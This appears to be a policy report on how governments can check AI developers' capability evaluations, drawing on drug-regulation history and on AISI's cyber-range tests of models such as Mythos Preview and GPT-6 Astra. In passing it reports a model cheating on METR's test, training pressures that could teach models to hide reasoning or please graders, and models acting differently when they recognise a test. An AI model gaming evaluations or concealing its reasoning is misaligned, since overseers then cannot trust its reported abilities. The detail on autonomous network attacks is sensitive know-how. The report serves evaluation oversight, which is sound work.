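Companies can also be honestly mistaken. OpenAI assured METR that it had put no direct pressure on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in training to hide misaligned reasoning. It later found that it had broken its own rule by letting AI graders see other models' private reasoning during some of their training, which could teach a model to write whatever pleases the grader. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the company found out only because it had built an automated system to look for this error. OpenAI did not list GPT-5.1-Codex-Max among the affected models, so its assurance may well have been correct, but its staff could have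 sincerely said the same about one of the affected models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar mistake at Anthropic, which exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the training process and went unnoticed across three models, including Mythos Preview.

A government can put more weight on a company's signed statement that it knows of no contradicting evidence if someone has searched for that evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company always signs when no such evidence exists. When the evidence does exist, a careful search finds it 70% of the time, and the company then admits it 90% of the time. The company would still sign in 37% of those cases, so it is about 2.7 times as likely to sign when there is no contradicting evidence as when there is. If nobody has searched and the staff would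 know of the evidence only 20% of the time, the company signs in 82% of cases and this likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2. Even if the company always admitted what it knew, the ratio would rise only to 1.25.

A company's signed statement that it has no evidence contradicting its evaluation results is worth almost nothing if the company hasn't looked for any, even if it is honest. Officials can give much more weight to a signed admission that such evidence exists, because a company has little reason to invent it. They can make a denial more informative by asking the company to name the tests it compared, give its highest internal score on similar tasks, and say who did the search. They should also ask it to promise a correction if it later finds a mistake.

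The outside tester's independence also matters. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR said it changed no conclusions as a result. It also warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion based on private information, so the public shouldn't treat the exercise as formal oversight.

### When outsiders ran the test

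The clearest disagreement between a developer and an outsider is over the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. OpenAI asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list, while SecureBio required them to pick every correct answer, which is much harder. OpenAI also used an early version with slightly different questions, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report.

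Both of SecureBio's scores are lower than OpenAI's, but they are more worrying because they show a nine-point improvement from one model to the next. OpenAI's easier format didn't show this improvement, probably because scores on it had already reached their limit. An official who looked only at whether the independent scores were higher or lower would have missed this.

In other cases, outside checks supported the developer's figures. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a little longer than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, which matched the mild improvement in the other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. ExploitBench verified Anthropic's results, though by checking transcripts rather than rerunning the model.

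Outside evaluators sometimes get more out of a model than the developer's own tools do. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with Codex, OpenAI's software for running it as an agent, and estimated a time horizon of under an hour. With METR's own software, the estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes. The comparison was preliminary and used somewhat different tasks, but the gap is large. In hacking tests, however, OpenAI got the stronger results. Its three internal tests put the same model well ahead of GPT-5, while the outside security company Irregular found the two broadly similar. OpenAI may have been better at eliciting the model's skills, or its tests may have suited the model better.

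Outsiders sometimes need the developer's numbers to interpret their own results. When cheating ruined METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Outsiders also rarely test a model without the developer's help. Of the 15 evaluation reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, only three had no company involvement, and all three were about Chinese models.

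If a government's score differs from the company's, the quickest way to find out why is to change either the software or the tasks while keeping the other fixed. The government can run the company's software on its own tasks, as METR did with Codex, and ask the company to run the government's software on the company's tasks. If the score changes with the software, the difference probably comes from elicitation, meaning how well each side drew out the model's abilities. If it changes only with the tasks, the two sides were measuring different things.

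## Inspecting how results were produced: medicines regulators

A company could delete some test runs or edit the transcripts before handing over what it says is the full set. Medicines regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A drug company usually pays for the trials of its own drug and can earn billions if they go well, so regulators have three layers of checks.

The first layer is the company's summary, which contains its trial reports and its case that the drug works and is safe enough to sell. A reviewer can spot a badly designed trial or an overconfident conclusion, but has to trust the numbers. The second layer is the data on each patient, such as dose, laboratory results and symptoms. With these, the regulator's statisticians can redo the company's calculations. They might find that the drug's benefit shrinks once the analysis includes patients who dropped out.

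The third layer is a visit, because the company's data may be false. At hospitals, inspectors compare the data with patients' medical records to check that the patients existed and had the results the company reported. At factories, they check that the company makes the drug as it said it would and that its quality tests took place. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't visit every factory before approving a drug. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), it may skip the visit if the factory has passed an inspection for a similar or more complex product and there are no new concerns.

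### Recalculating or reading

The FDA routinely receives patient-level data in electronic form, and its statisticians use them to check the company's analyses. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, has traditionally relied on the company's own analyses. *Clinical trials raw data pilot* (Rueckbeil, 2024) explains that EMA can request the data but does not get them by default. EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* says that companies send the agency summaries, or lists of individual patients' results as PDF files. A reviewer can look up one patient in a PDF, but recalculating a whole trial's result from one is slow. For the same reason, a government that gets an AI company's test transcripts should ask for files that its own software can sort and count.

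In 2022 EMA began a pilot in which companies could volunteer electronic patient data. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications, up to December 2023. Of the participants who responded to a survey, 83% saw a benefit for assessing the medicine, and 93% saw one for choosing which trial sites to inspect. Reviewers could answer some of their own questions without asking the company. They found the data most useful for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits did not clearly outweigh their risks.

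The pilot is weak evidence about how often companies' analyses mislead regulators, because the participants were rating their own project and a company with something to hide had no reason to volunteer. It does show that access to data creates work for specialists, since the European agencies needed more people who could do statistical programming. EMA's *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025) reports that the pilot had included ten applications by June 2025, and estimates that a new EU medicines law will take effect in 2028 or later. EMA is aiming for "US-style" routine submission of raw trial data in 2028, according to the headline of Pink Sheet's *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical Trial Raw Data*.

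### What the published antidepressant trials left out

Researchers can use the FDA's files to measure how far a company's published evidence can differ from its full evidence. To get a drug approved, a company must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA, including those that failed. Turner and colleagues (2008) took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the medical journals for the same trials (*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*).

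| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor reading the journals would have seen 51 trials, 94% of them apparently positive. In the FDA's files, which covered 74 trials, 51% were positive. Of the 74 trials, 31% were unpublished, and Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies or journals were responsible. The journals also overstated the drugs' average benefit over a placebo by 32%, at 0.41 standard deviations compared with 0.31 in the FDA's files. For individual drugs, the overstatement ranged from 11% to 69%. The drugs still beat the placebo in the FDA's data, so selective publication had exaggerated a real effect.

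Journals reported positive results for 97% of the trials that the FDA considered positive and 31% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 3. A positive paper therefore raised the chance that the FDA considered the trial positive only from 51% to 77%. A missing paper was much more informative. Of the trials that the FDA didn't consider positive, 61% went unpublished, against 3% of the positive ones, a ratio of about 23. But a doctor could use this information only if they knew that the trial had taken place. An official reviewing an AI company's results should likewise ask for a list of every test the company ran, even if the company won't release all the scores, because a company that wants its model to look safe has a reason to leave out the highest scores on tests of dangerous capabilities.

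In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA considered 15 positive, and journals had reported all 15 accurately. Of the other 15, journals had reported seven accurately and had never published six. The remaining two appeared in a single paper, which used a different method for handling dropouts and presented a positive result. The share of unsuccessful trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%, and the inflation of the average benefit had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. In an analysis limited to doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the inflation disappeared.

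The sample is small and covers only one class of drugs, but the improvement followed several reforms. From 2005, leading journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and in 2007 a US law made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major role, though lawsuits and bad publicity might have changed companies' behaviour anyway.

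### Ranbaxy

Statisticians can recalculate a result only from the records they receive, and Ranbaxy, once India's largest drug company, invented some of its records. Ranbaxy made generics, cheaper copies of existing drugs. The maker of a generic doesn't have to repeat the original trials, so regulators depend heavily on the maker's own tests of whether the copy matches the original and how long it lasts in storage.

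In 2004 Dinesh Thakur, a manager at the drugmaker Ranbaxy, worked on an internal review that found invented or missing test data behind drugs the company sold in dozens of countries. He resigned the next year and wrote to the FDA in August 2005. FDA inspectors visited two of Ranbaxy's Indian plants in 2006 and found incomplete testing records. In September 2008 the agency blocked imports of about 30 drugs from those plants. In May 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven felonies related to falsified quality data (Eban 2019, *Bottle of Lies*) and paid $500 million in fines and settlements. Its American subsidiary admitted that it had run some storage tests within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart to show how the drug aged.

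The agency had an insider's account, legal powers and its own inspectors, but the import ban still came three years after Thakur's letter, and the guilty plea came almost eight years after it.

The practice continued after the plea. In January 2014 the FDA planned a surprise Monday inspection of another Ranbaxy plant, but the official in charge feared a leak and moved it to Sunday. According to Eban, the inspectors found dozens of workers preparing documents for the next day, including backdated records of training, cleaning and laboratory work. A notebook on one desk listed the documents they still had to forge. If the inspectors had come on Monday, they might have seen a complete set of records.

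Inspections of other companies found a different kind of problem. In November 2013 the FDA inspected a Gujarat plant belonging to Sun Pharma, which later bought Ranbaxy. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that workers there were running "trial" tests on drug samples. Such tests let a company retest a sample unofficially until it passes, and then record only the official test. The inspectors had proof that an employee had deleted the data from at least one trial test. At Marck Biosciences, another Indian company, inspectors found unofficial records that often listed significantly more defects than the official ones, according to RAPS. Even careful analysis of the records these companies kept for regulators would not have revealed either practice.

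### With and without notice

American drug factories have long had almost no warning of FDA inspections. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) found that foreign factories generally got up to 12 weeks' notice, and that inspectors often relied on translators supplied by the factory. Some companies also arranged the inspectors' travel. Eban describes hotel staff in India who passed on inspectors' itineraries, and companies that took inspectors shopping or to the Taj Mahal. The FDA cancelled one announced inspection because the company said that strikers were blocking the entrance, and later accused the company of inventing the strike (Mezher, *FDA Warns Indian Firm for Impeding Inspection*, 2017).

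The surprise visit to Ranbaxy was the first in an FDA programme that gave Indian factories short notice or none. Eban reports that the share of inspections with the most serious finding, called "official action indicated", rose by almost 60%. The increase may overstate the effect of surprise, because the FDA had no comparison group of similar factories that still got notice, and the Ranbaxy scandal may have made inspectors more suspicious everywhere.

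The programme ended in the summer of 2015. Eban says the FDA gave no explanation, and points to political pressure to approve more cheap drugs. GAO later reported that the FDA ended the programme because it had no adequate protocol or criteria for judging its success, and because the agency wanted to analyse the results before going further. Both accounts could be partly true. If the FDA had planned a proper comparison in 2014, the programme would have been harder to end without an argument about the results.

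In March 2022 the FDA began a better-designed pilot in India and China, with about 250 unannounced inspections (72 hours' notice or less) and 250 announced ones (at least eight weeks' notice) planned. GAO found that by May 2024 the FDA had started 110 unannounced inspections but only 32 announced ones, and that officials expected the final evaluation to take several more years. For safety, the FDA sent two inspectors on unannounced inspections instead of the usual one. In the first phase in India, one factory had closed and staff at another said it wasn't ready, so the inspectors had to go elsewhere.

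The FDA announced in May 2025 that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, apparently without waiting for the final evaluation. It said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as in the United States, even though foreign factories received advance notice. Announced inspections can therefore still find serious problems, but the comparison doesn't show how many the notice hides, because foreign factories may have more problems to begin with. The agency made more unannounced inspections of Indian and Chinese drug factories in fiscal year 2026 than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

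What happened at Ranbaxy is better evidence than either statistic, because it proves that a company with advance notice of an inspection can forge records in time for the visit. Nobody has published a good estimate of how often this happens.

Inspectors can also request records remotely, as the FDA did when the pandemic stopped most travel. GAO noted that such reviews are not a substitute for routine factory inspections. A company can falsify the records it sends, as RAPS's *FDA warns firm in India for falsified logbooks* illustrates. But the FDA can't send inspectors everywhere. In fiscal year 2023, it made 1,065 drug inspections, while about 4,700 factories were subject to inspection.

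### Relying on another country's inspectors

Regulators save visits by using each other's inspections. A 2012 US law allowed the FDA to recognise a foreign regulator's inspections, but only after deciding that the regulator could meet American requirements. Under a 2017 agreement with the EU, the FDA assessed each member country's authority separately. It looked at their laws, conflict-of-interest rules and how they carried out inspections. Its staff had also been watching European authorities audit one another since 2014. The FDA accepted the first eight authorities in November 2017 and finished the assessments in July 2019. The EU assessed the FDA in return.

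The FDA can use a European inspection report in place of its own visit, and since March 2020 this has included European inspections in countries such as India and China. It still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. According to GAO, when the FDA gets a report from a regulator whose inspections it has not formally recognised, it treats the report as one piece of evidence among several.

No agreement of this kind seems to exist for AI tests, but governments that can't test a model themselves may want to rely on Britain's AISI. Before treating AISI's result as a substitute for its own, a government should establish four things:

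- *Competence.* Both could test a model whose weights anyone can download, using their own methods, and then compare scores. If AISI gets much more out of the model, the other government has a reason to trust AISI's elicitation over its own.
- *Independence.* The government should ask who chose the tasks, and whether the developer could delay the report or remove anything from it. It should also ask what Britain wanted from the company at the time.
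- *The full report.* A published summary may leave out the budget, the failed attempts and the safeguards in use. AISI might need the developer's permission to share these.
- *The version.* AISI's April results for Mythos Preview, for example, are only indirect evidence about Mythos 5.

Until it has these answers, a government could treat AISI's report the way the FDA treats reports from regulators it hasn't recognised. A finding that an attack worked will usually be easier to rely on than a finding that it failed, because another government's experts can check the log of the successful attack. If five governments cite the same AISI test, they are all relying on a single test.

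Unlike medicines inspectors, who examine how a company produced its own results, AISI mostly tests models itself. It also can't turn up at a company's offices and demand its records. So even someone who fully trusted AISI would have many unanswered questions about a developer's own evaluations.

### What inspectors could look for at an AI company

The antidepressant trials and Ranbaxy suggest different checks for an evaluation that an AI company runs itself. With raw records, such as full test transcripts, a reviewer can expose selective analysis by applying another scoring rule or noticing that the published result leaves out some attempts. But if the company invented records, or never kept the embarrassing ones, someone has to inspect the systems that produced the records.

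The AI equivalent of Sun Pharma's trial tests would be an evaluation that staff run repeatedly and report once. The evaluation team could leave the extra runs out of its transcripts, but the company's computers would probably still have traces of them. Other teams often keep the computing job logs, internal bills and records of who used the model, which makes these harder to alter consistently. If a company reported 250 attempts and the logs showed 900, inspectors would know to ask why. The explanation might be innocent, such as crashes or practice runs.

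Advance notice of an inspection might matter even more at an AI company than at a drug factory. Ranbaxy needed dozens of workers to forge its records, whereas an AI company could have its own model write thousands of plausible transcripts overnight. There is no public evidence that any leading company has done this. A company could largely rule out forgery after the fact by publishing a hash commitment to its transcripts as each run finished. Hashes wouldn't help if the company faked the transcripts from the start or left some runs unhashed, so inspectors would still need the logs.

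Inspectors could also pick a few reported results at random, watch the engineers find the original files, and rerun a sample of the tests. They should bring their own technical staff. If company engineers have to explain every log, the inspectors depend on the company, much like FDA staff who use a factory's translator. The FDA has planned a pilot with independent interpreters for years, but said in July 2025 that it couldn't start without more resources, according to GAO.

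*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for AI companies' security. Its strictest option would give a US agency the power to audit and visit developers, and would protect whistleblowers. The same visits could cover evaluation records. Protecting whistleblowers may be at least as valuable as the visits, since a former employee told the FDA the scale of Ranbaxy's fraud before its inspectors found much of the evidence.

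### Where the comparison fails

A medicines regulator can refuse to approve a drug, so a company that wants to sell it has to open its files and factories to inspection. Most outside governments have no such power over an AI developer. Even the FDA finds it hard to refuse a product that people need. *Threat in Your Medicine Cabinet* (Hwang et al., 2025), a ProPublica investigation, found that over a dozen years the agency exempted drugs from import bans on at least 22 foreign factories that had violated critical standards. It barred one factory after inspectors described a "cascade of failure" there in 2022, then allowed in more than 20 of the factory's drugs. A government that depends on a company's model to defend its networks might make similar exceptions.

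Drug trials also follow a written protocol that specifies the main outcome and the method of analysis. The FDA gets the protocol before the trial starts, so the company can't easily hide the trial or change the main outcome later. AI developers rarely publish anything comparable. Without a protocol, even a complete set of transcripts may not show which score the company originally meant to report. A register of planned AI tests would help, but somebody would have to enforce it. Turner and colleagues noted that fines for breaking the US law on reporting trials had passed $5 billion, and that the government had not collected them.

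A late-stage drug trial can involve hundreds of patients and take years, so regulators can't rerun it to check the result. Many AI tests take hours or days, which makes it easier for a company to run extra tests and hide them, but also allows a government with access to the model to repeat a test itself.

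## Testing the model through an API

A government with API access can set its own tasks, repeat them and keep every transcript. But the model runs on the developer's servers, with settings the developer controls, so testers should get those settings in writing before the first run.

### Agreeing on the conditions

Some of the conditions concern *tokens*, the short pieces of text (often parts of words) that a model reads and writes. Developers charge by the token and limit how many a customer can use per minute.

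| Condition | What to ask for | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | An exact identifier, and notice of any change during the tests | The developer updates the model halfway through, and the results mix two versions |
| Refusals | A helpful-only version | A refusal looks like a lack of ability |
| Filters | Input and output filters switched off | A filter stops an attack that the model could have finished |
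| Reasoning | The model's full written reasoning | Testers can't tell whether the model was stuck or unwilling |
| Rate limits | Enough tokens per minute to run many attempts at once | Access ends before testers have a useful sample |
| Privacy | A promise not to keep the tasks or train on them | The next model has already seen the test |
| Publication | A right to publish, with agreed limits on what the developer can remove | The public sees only the results that suit the developer |

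The first four are part of the lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose. They also warn that the rate limits on a public version can keep the sample too small to mean much. (Proving that customers later get the same checkpoint takes other methods.)

If the developer won't supply a helpful-only version, testers should count refusals separately from failures. Suppose a model refuses 8 of 20 attempts, succeeds in 6 and fails in 6. Its success rate is 30% of all attempts, but 50% of the 12 it didn't refuse. Neither figure is quite the rate a helpful-only version would have, since the model may refuse some kinds of task more often than others.

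### Writing tasks and keeping them private

Testers can use private tasks so that a model won't have learned the answers in training, but this may work only once, because every task sent through an API reaches the developer's servers. A developer that promises not to train on the tasks could still train on them by accident, just as OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally exposed models' reasoning to the training process. A government should therefore hold some tasks back for later models.

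Testers also need separate tasks for practice. During elicitation they try different prompts, tools and settings, and keep whatever works best. Some of those choices work only because they suit the practice tasks, so a score on the same tasks would be too high. The AI Security Institute therefore does its elicitation on one set of tasks and measures performance on another. It also tries to match its prompts to the attacker it is worried about. To measure how much a model would help a beginner, testers can take prompts from recorded sessions with beginners, who ask worse questions than an expert would.

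Hacking tasks are fairly easy to score. In a *capture-the-flag* challenge, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and a program can check whether the text is correct. Biology questions often need written answers, so AISI has domain experts write a marking scheme, uses a language model to apply it, and calibrates the grading model's scores against those of human experts.

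### Running other models on the same tasks

Testers should give the same tasks, tools and budget to at least one model whose abilities they already know. If a model that usually does well fails everything, the test setup is probably broken. If a much weaker model also succeeds, the tasks are too easy to tell good models apart.

This spring, AISI's hacking tasks were too easy to show the limit of Claude Mythos Preview's ability. AISI estimates how long a task can be, in hours of expert work, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, only six tasks in this set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI had deliberately kept the model's budget low. The hour figures are also rough, because AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third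 of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

An easy test can also hide a large gap between two models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports average success rates on simulated network attacks of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On a harder network that AISI built, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none.

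### Setting the computing budget

A model that works as an agent can use extra tokens to check its work or try another route after a failure. These tokens add to its *inference-time compute*, the computing power it uses while working on a task rather than during training. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two simulated networks and finds that performance rises with the logarithm of this compute, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same amount of progress. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no extra skill, so an attacker could get this improvement by paying for more tokens.

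A later AISI study covered seven benchmarks, including software development and hacking. Success rates rose by up to 25% with more computing power, and newer models gained the most, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. A computing budget that was ample for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's, and using the same budget for both can understate the newer model's improvement.

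Fixed token budgets still let evaluators compare results over several years. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter tasks for this reason, though it says the limit understates what recent models can do. A government could do the same and add a second series of tests with a much larger budget, to find out what the model can do when money is less of a constraint.

Beyond some point, a larger budget mostly wastes tokens. AISI points to a measure that Irregular proposed, the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at $200 each, so each success costs about $667. If doubling the budget to $400 per attempt raises the successes to 8 of 10, each success costs $500. A sensible attacker would then choose the larger budget, and the testers should too.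 They should also plot the model's progress against the tokens it has used. If the line is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

### AISI's results for Mythos Preview

AISI's April assessment, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reports two kinds of test. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged five runs for each model, with up to 50 million tokens per run. The text doesn't give the number of expert tasks, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. Testers also learn less from five runs at one task than from single runs at five tasks, since a model often fails the same task repeatedly.

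The other test was closer to a real attack. It used a *cyber range*, a simulated network on which a model can practise attacks without harming anyone. AISI's range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts using up to 100 million tokens in each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

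Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the equipment.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which had the same name as the earlier one. In May, AISI reported that this checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

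Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) says that Anthropic gave its partners the stronger checkpoint on 7 April, while some testers had used an earlier internal one. If AISI's first results came from that earlier version, as Epoch AI's account implies, its April assessment understated the capabilities of a model that Apple and Microsoft already had. The difference between checkpoints also explains some of the disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was special. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first Mythos checkpoint, so people who called the two models equal may have been right about the version whose results they had seen.

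AISI concluded from its April results that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the test ranges had no active defenders and lacked many common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also didn't state in its April post whether Anthropic's safeguards were off. Readers would need to know this before treating the 3 in 10 as the model's true success rate.

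### How much ten attempts can show

Going from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 looks like a doubling, but a model's results vary from one attempt to the next. A *95% confidence interval* gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the exact method works as follows:

1. Find the lowest plausible rate. If the true rate were about 7%, the model would have only a 2.5% chance of getting three or more successes.
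2. Find the highest. If the true rate were about 65%, the model would have only a 2.5% chance of getting three or fewer.
3. The interval is everything in between, from 7% to 65%.

The same method gives 26% to 88% for 6 successes in 10. Any true rate between 26% and 65% fits both results.

Testing the difference directly is better than comparing the intervals, which can overlap even when one checkpoint is better. By Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples, two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The likelihood ratio is also small, since even the best-fitting true rates, 30% and 60%, make these results only about 2.5 times as likely as a shared rate of 45% would. So these runs alone don't establish that the later checkpoint is better at The Last Ones.

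Other evidence suggests that the later checkpoint is probably better than the earlier one. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into an index and judged the later checkpoint to be much stronger. The index includes AISI's ranges, so it is not fully independent of AISI's results, but ExploitBench and ExploitGym also contributed a lot to the later checkpoint's lead.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, testers would need 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint. If they can't run that many, they can learn more from each attempt by counting the steps the model completes. An attempt that stops at step 31 and one that stops at step 2 are both failures, but the first is much stronger evidence that the model is dangerous.

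### When every attempt fails

The later checkpoint completed the Cooling Tower range three times, but that doesn't prove the first checkpoint couldn't complete it.

If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For more than about 30 attempts, 3/*n* is nearly the same.

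| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Ten failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. Even the 1% limit may not be very reassuring, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, and an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt costs $168, the typical cost of a successful run in AISI's latest tests, a success would cost about $16,800 on average.

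The limit also applies only to the prompts, tools and budget that the testers used. The formula treats the 300 attempts as a random sample of this model's attacks on this network with that setup, so the limit doesn't apply to an attacker who writes a better prompt or gives the model ten times as many tokens. Changing the setup can have a large effect. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with two sets of agent software, for example, its estimates of the model's time horizon differed by a factor of more than two.

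Testers with 300 attempts might do better to divide them among ten different setups. If every attempt fails, they can then rule out only success rates above about 10% for each setup, instead of 1% for a single setup, but they are less likely to miss a capability that appears only with a particular tool. They could also use several networks, because 300 failures on one network might all have the same cause, such as a single security measure that the model can't get past.

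### Reading the transcripts

A model may fail a task because it refused, ran out of tokens, lost its connection when the test software crashed, or tried hard and got stuck, and a success rate doesn't show which. Only the last is good evidence of a limit on what the model can do, and even then it matters where the model got stuck, as AISI's explanation of Cooling Tower shows. Charnock and colleagues say that seeing a model's reasoning helps testers distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from real limits. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

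Testers need to check successes too, since a model may have found a leaked password or a fault in the network that no real company would have. Nobody can read everything with budgets of 100 million tokens, but testers can have software flag refusals, crashes and repeated commands. They can then read every successful attempt from the first suspicious step onwards, and a random sample of the failed ones.

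After reading the transcripts, testers should publish the number of failures from each cause. "The model failed all 20 attempts" might become "the model refused 3 attempts, ran out of tokens in 9 and got stuck at the same login page in 8". An official would then know that a larger token budget could change the result.

### Zero Energy

AISI's most recent tests illustrate hands-on testing and how it can go wrong. On 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported results for Zero Energy, a new range that it had made much harder than The Last Ones. AISI had deliberately left a weak route through The Last Ones but left none through Zero Energy, so a model had to discover a way in that the range's builders didn't know about.

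The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separately managed parts, for office work, administration and research, and defences such as antivirus-style protection on its machines. A model starts on a computer with access to the network but no passwords. To succeed, it must recover a scrambled copy of the password for the research network's main administrator account, which would let it take control of the Windows machines there. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and gave them this goal but no other help.

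| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took nearly three times as long. Many headlines gave the fastest time, about five hours.

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Excluding that run seems fair because the fault had nothing to do with the model. The zero-success formula, applied in reverse, gives a 95% lower limit of about 76% on the success rate for 11 successes in 11 runs. Counting the twelfth run as a failure would reduce that to about 66%. Either way, the model beats this range most of the time.

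The more serious fault was a mistake in the network's router settings. The models were supposed to start outside the company's protected systems and break into an outward-facing machine first, but the mistake let them disguise their connections as internal and reach the protected systems directly. AISI calls this starting point "assumed compromise" because the attacker starts with access to the inside of the network.

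The 23 successes therefore show that the models can take over this network from a foothold without any passwords, but not that they can get the foothold. They might well be able to, and AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The fault probably affects the comparison with Sol less, because if Sol ran on the same faulty network, it had the same advantage and still failed. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

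A fault like this is especially hard to catch on a range with no planted route, such as Zero Energy, because the testers hoped to see unexpected routes and wouldn't take one as a sign of a fault. On The Last Ones, testers can compare a successful run with the 32 steps they planned, and a run that skips six of them will stand out.

Other features of the range may have made the task easier or harder. Zorz reports that AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects some stored passwords, because it didn't work well with the software that simulated the network. This might have helped the models, whose goal was to steal a stored password, though Credential Guard doesn't protect every place where Windows keeps one. The machines also lacked security updates from September onwards. Automated protection was running, but no human or AI defenders responded to it. The network was small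 and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

AISI disclosed all of this. It also described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software, a larger budget or a human helper might improve on them. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Irregular's September assessment had found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This may not contradict AISI's result, because Irregular had different targets and possibly a different budget, and a network with a faulty router and Credential Guard turned off is arguably not fully hardened. But an official who had read the September finding as an upper limit on the model's abilities would have had to reconsider within three months.

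AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in the company's safety framework. These results are much stronger evidence than the rating alone, because OpenAI didn't design the range or run the test. But AISI tested the models without their safeguards. OpenAI told the Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for high-risk requests, and the Zero Energy results don't measure how well those work.

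A government that wants to use the result could restate it like this:

In November 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, took administrator control of the research systems in a small simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The model could reach internal systems from the start but had no passwords. Nobody defended the network or helped the model. A typical attempt cost $168.

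### What a short test period costs

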